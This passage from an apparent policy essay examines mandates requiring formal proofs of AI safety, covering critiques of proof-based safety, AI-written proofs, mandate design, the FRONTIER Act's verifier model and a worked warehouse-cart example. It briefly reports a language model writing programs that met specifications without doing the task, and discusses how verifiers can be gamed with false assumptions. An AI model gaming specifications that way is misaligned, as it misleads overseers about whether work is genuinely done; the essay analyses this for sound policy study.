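Omohundro goes further and argues that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist, because of Gödel's completeness theorem. This isn't true of programs in general. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that follow from the chosen axioms, and some true statements about programs don't. If every program that runs forever had a proof that it does, a computer could determine whether any program finishes by running it while searching for such a proof. Turing proved that no computer can do this for every program. If a machine with limited memory is safe, a proof always exists, since one could list every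 state it can reach, but the list may be far too long to write down.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs won't give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. At best they will cover rough approximations of what a system does, over short periods. Sciences such as biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for deriving the consequences of an action.

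Omohundro replied that engineers build bridges that last for generations without waiting for complete rules, by using equations, tables of material properties and design rules whose limits they know. They could write those rules in a formal language such as Lean and require a proof that each design follows them. Anyone could then check a design without trusting the person or AI that produced it.

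The reply answers part of the objection, but design rules work partly because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still collapses. The language model that Tan trained did something similar when it wrote programs that met the specifications but didn't do the task.

Design flaws are also only one cause of accidents. Omohundro pointed to the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. A proof about the ship's design wouldn't have covered a skipped repair or a manager who cut corners. Omohundro would extend formal rules to manufacture and maintenance, but the proof would then depend on accurate sensors and records.

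Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, suggest requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

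Moving the problem can still be useful because a written world model gives critics something to test. Experiments showed, for example, that Appendix K overestimated the temperature of reactor fuel. But where nobody can run such tests, a proof based on the model may give people more confidence than they should have.

Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI safe. Conventional software can't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and an AI tool becomes an agent as soon as someone writes a short loop that prompts it for the next action and carries that action out.

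*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares what safety tests show about cars and about neural networks. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at lower speeds, because physics links the two. There is no similar theory for predicting a neural network's answers to new questions from its answers to tested ones. In the paper's example, a regulator tests a talking toy with a list of safe and dangerous requests. All the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help", so the toy could pass by refusing every request that contains that word. It could then still explain how to build a bomb to a child who phrases the request differently.

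Tests can still provide some evidence that a system is safe. If 3,000 randomly chosen uses produce no failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, as long as later uses resemble the tested ones. That estimate may not hold under attack, because attackers look for uses unlike those tested.

A proof covers every input, so the toy example supports using proof where it is possible. But Stanovsky and colleagues think proof is infeasible for large models, noting that even checking whether a language model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete. They would require human approval in high-risk uses. In low-risk uses, they would have developers define the possible failures and warn users that nobody can fully prevent them.

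A few lines of ordinary code could also easily guarantee the capital letter, by capitalising the start of every sentence before the user sees it. A proof about those lines would hold whatever the model wrote. In practice, designing for proof often means adding simple code like this. This approach doesn't work for "never gives dangerous advice", because nobody can write a short program that recognises all dangerous advice.

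### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, proofs about software took too much work for most developers. The team that verified seL4, the core of a small operating system, reported in 2009 that verifying about 8,700 lines of code had taken some 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. In the Vero benchmark, GPT-5.5 proved most of the specifications for its own programs in at most 90 minutes per project. The projects aren't directly comparable with seL4, but the work required has plainly fallen a lot.

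Proofs that are easy to produce help most when a verifier rejects a safe system because of loose approximation or a time limit. The developer can have an AI search for a proof and send it to a checker, without redesigning the system or waiting for a better verifier.

They help less with neural networks, because a short proof may not exist. One harmful input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to show that no input is harmful. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some safe networks have no proof of reasonable length. Developers would still have to train such networks to be easy to verify, and accept the loss of accuracy.

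A better prover still can't verify a safe system against a specification that is too strict, and it will find the gaps in a weak specification sooner.

People still have to choose the specification and compare the world model with reality. Suppose this work costs $200,000 for some product, and finding the proof costs $1 million. If AI makes finding the proof ten times cheaper, the total falls from $1.2 million to $300,000. Making it free would save only another $100,000. At that point, a mandate's cost and reliability depend mostly on work a proof checker can't confirm.

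### Designing the mandate

A regulator can't choose how developers respond to a rejection, but can make some responses easier than others. Each design choice below also gives someone a way to exploit the requirement.

| Design choice | Response it discourages | Response it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Developers supply proofs, and a small checker confirms them | Rearranging safe systems to suit a weak verifier | Hiding a false assumption in the proof |
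| Start with narrow properties | Leaving the market | Advertising a narrow approval as general safety |
| Allow marked and audited exceptions | Secret workarounds | Claiming exceptions for convenience |
| Allow appeal to a more precise check | Withdrawing or redesigning safe systems | Appealing on behalf of unsafe ones |
| Publish false-rejection rates and set review dates | Giving up on a check that nobody improves | Pressing for a weaker specification |
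| Accept run-time limits where proof fails | Withdrawing useful systems | Relying on a shutdown that is itself dangerous |
| Cover internal use | Keeping unapproved systems in-house | Moving the work abroad |

The technical evidence is strongest for having developers supply the proofs. BCF used such proofs to get the Linux kernel to accept most of a set of previously rejected programs. Vero shows that a rule requiring such proofs would also need a specification that the developer can't edit and a list of permitted assumptions. Neither example is evidence of how companies would behave under a legal mandate.

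Verifying narrow properties has a good record too. Astrée reached zero false alarms on Airbus's software partly because it checked only for run-time errors. Makers of DNA synthesis machines could similarly start by proving that a machine never makes any sequence on a fixed list of known dangerous ones, even though they can't prove that a new sequence is harmless. This would be useful, though it wouldn't protect against dangers missing from the list. Omohundro now describes similarly modest goals, such as software and hardware without exploitable flaws, as the most promising early uses of proof.

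The main evidence for allowing marked exceptions comes from Rust, since Android's Rust code has had very few vulnerabilities even though it contains unsafe blocks. The kernel's buggy helper functions show the risk of leaving exceptions unmarked. A regulator should know how much of each system is exempt from proof, and should worry if that share keeps growing.

The closest precedent for appeals is the NRC's decision to accept a full realistic analysis in place of Appendix K. Appealing therefore meant providing better evidence rather than finding a more sympathetic reviewer.

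The evidence for publishing false-rejection rates is indirect. Google tracks how reviewers respond to its analysers, but a regulator can't count false rejections as easily. The regulator could publish how many rejections later proofs have overturned, and run the verifier on systems already known to be safe to see how many it rejects. Setting dates to review the rule would help because regulators can be slow to change one, as the NRC was with Appendix K.

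Run-time limits worked well in tests of ePass on kernel programs. They suit systems that can stop safely. A cart usually can, but an aircraft can't, so the rule has to specify what happens after the limit takes effect.

Extending checks to internal use would stop companies from avoiding a release test by keeping risky models in-house, but nobody has yet tested this requirement. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply its checks to both internal use and release, and would require assessments of the largest developers at least every six months.

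### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would give these assessments to *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government. Fathom, which promotes this model, describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* as a market in which the government sets the desired safety outcomes, licensed experts compete to verify them, and AI companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity.

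The FRONTIER Act would make verification mandatory for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The House sent the bill to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer's precautions must be good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Checking this would not be verification in the mathematical sense, because experts can reasonably disagree about whether the precautions are good enough, and no proof would settle the matter.

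Under the bill, a bad assessment would not automatically stop a release. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to report what it had done about them, though regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. A proof mandate puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the bill puts it on the government. The bill would therefore block few safe models, but it could leave in use a model that nobody can show to be safe.

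AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI also published, objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Defenders of this arrangement expect competition to produce better technical standards. Both could be right. Suppose one verifier rejects 20 per cent of safe systems and two others reject 5 per cent, one because it has better tools and the other because it makes fewer checks. Developers gain equally from using either of the latter two, and the rejection rate doesn't show which one has the better tools. A regulator could find out by covertly submitting test cases with known faults.

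*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that supports the worry about payment. When factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Rechecking might work less well for AI, because judging an AI company's precautions is harder than measuring emissions.

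The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem. When an auditor checks whether a developer follows its own safety policies, the bill would bar the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to later regulations and requires a yearly report to Congress on the IVOs' independence. But even a verifier paid a fixed fee has reason to please a client who could hire someone else next year.

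But the bill's penalties would give an IVO a reason to be too strict. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had recommended the right corrections and the developer had ignored them. The bill does not list rejecting safe models as a ground for losing the licence. An IVO would thus have reasons to be both too lenient and too strict, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

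A verifier may also face little threat of losing its licence. If a lax verifier's approvals led to a catastrophe once in 100 years on average, it would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for a decade. If a catastrophe happened, the bill would make the verifier immune from almost all lawsuits. Officials could order extra assessments to check its findings, which might expose false rejections as well as false approvals, but developers would have no right to demand them.

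AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that the people judging the risk have their own money at stake. Insurance could also make false rejections less harmful, because a safe system that is hard to assess might get a high premium instead of being barred. But it works poorly for the largest harms. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion.

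The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a voluntary AI verification pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031, with up to five verification organisations. Each will propose its own definition of acceptable risk for the state to approve, so the organisations could compete by offering a specification that is easier to meet as well as a more accurate check.

In Connecticut's pilot, a developer whose model passes can use that as evidence if someone sues over an injury or damaged property, but not against the state. Developers who expect a false rejection can stay out. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after only 15 months. It may consider how many companies took part and how the pilot affected innovation, but the General Assembly's list of suggested criteria doesn't include false rejections. Without a count of them, evaluators will find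 it hard to tell whether companies stayed out because the checks were inaccurate or because passing was worth too little.

### One component under a mandate

The warehouse cart shows how these choices would work together. Suppose the law requires proof that the cart can stop for any obstacle up to 5 metres away, assuming brakes with b = 2. The highest safe speed at a distance of d metres is then 2√d. The network in effect drives at 1.8√d, so it needs 0.81d metres to stop and meets the specification at every distance.

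The developer submits it. The verifier divides the 5 metres into ten equal pieces and, for each piece, compares the highest speed the network might output with the lowest speed limit. Between 2 and 2.5 metres, the highest speed is 2.85 metres per second and the lowest limit is 2.83, so that piece fails, although the network doesn't exceed the limit at any distance. The five pieces beyond 2.5 metres pass, but the five nearer ones fail, so the verifier rejects the cart.

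If the law allows an appeal to a more precise check, the developer can ask for the input range to be split into smaller pieces. Using 50 pieces leaves only the last half metre before an obstacle unproved, and using 500 reduces that to the last 5 centimetres. Checking 500 pieces takes little compute for one input, but if the speed also depended on the load, the slope and the state of the battery, splitting each of the four inputs into 500 pieces would make 62.5 billion combinations.

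The developer could *redesign* the network for the original verifier, so that the cart drives at 1.4√d and stops once it is within half a metre of an obstacle. All ten pieces would then pass. The slower cart would have more room for error if its brakes were worse than expected, but it would lose 22 per cent of its speed and could no longer pull up close to a shelf.

A run-time limit works better here. A few lines of code can calculate 2√d and pass on the lower of that speed and the network's. The proof is short and holds for any network. Since this network never exceeds the limit, the limit never slows the cart.

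The developer could instead use the check with 50 pieces, mark the last half metre as an exception, and ask reviewers to accept test results for it. If 3,000 varied test stops produced no collision, the reviewers would have fair evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the cart has to stop and what it might hit.

A developer can game the check by putting a false assumption in the world model. If the regulator accepts a claim that b is never below 4, the permitted speed rises to 2.83√d. A cart driving at 2.5√d would then provably meet the specification, but on a floor where b is really 2, it would need 1.56 metres to stop for an obstacle 1 metre away. A proof checker can't detect that the value of b is wrong, so someone has to measure it by testing the brakes.

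The developer might also withdraw the network and sell the cart for people to drive. The law would then have kept out a safe network, and it would have made the warehouse more dangerous if human drivers hit things more often than the network would have.
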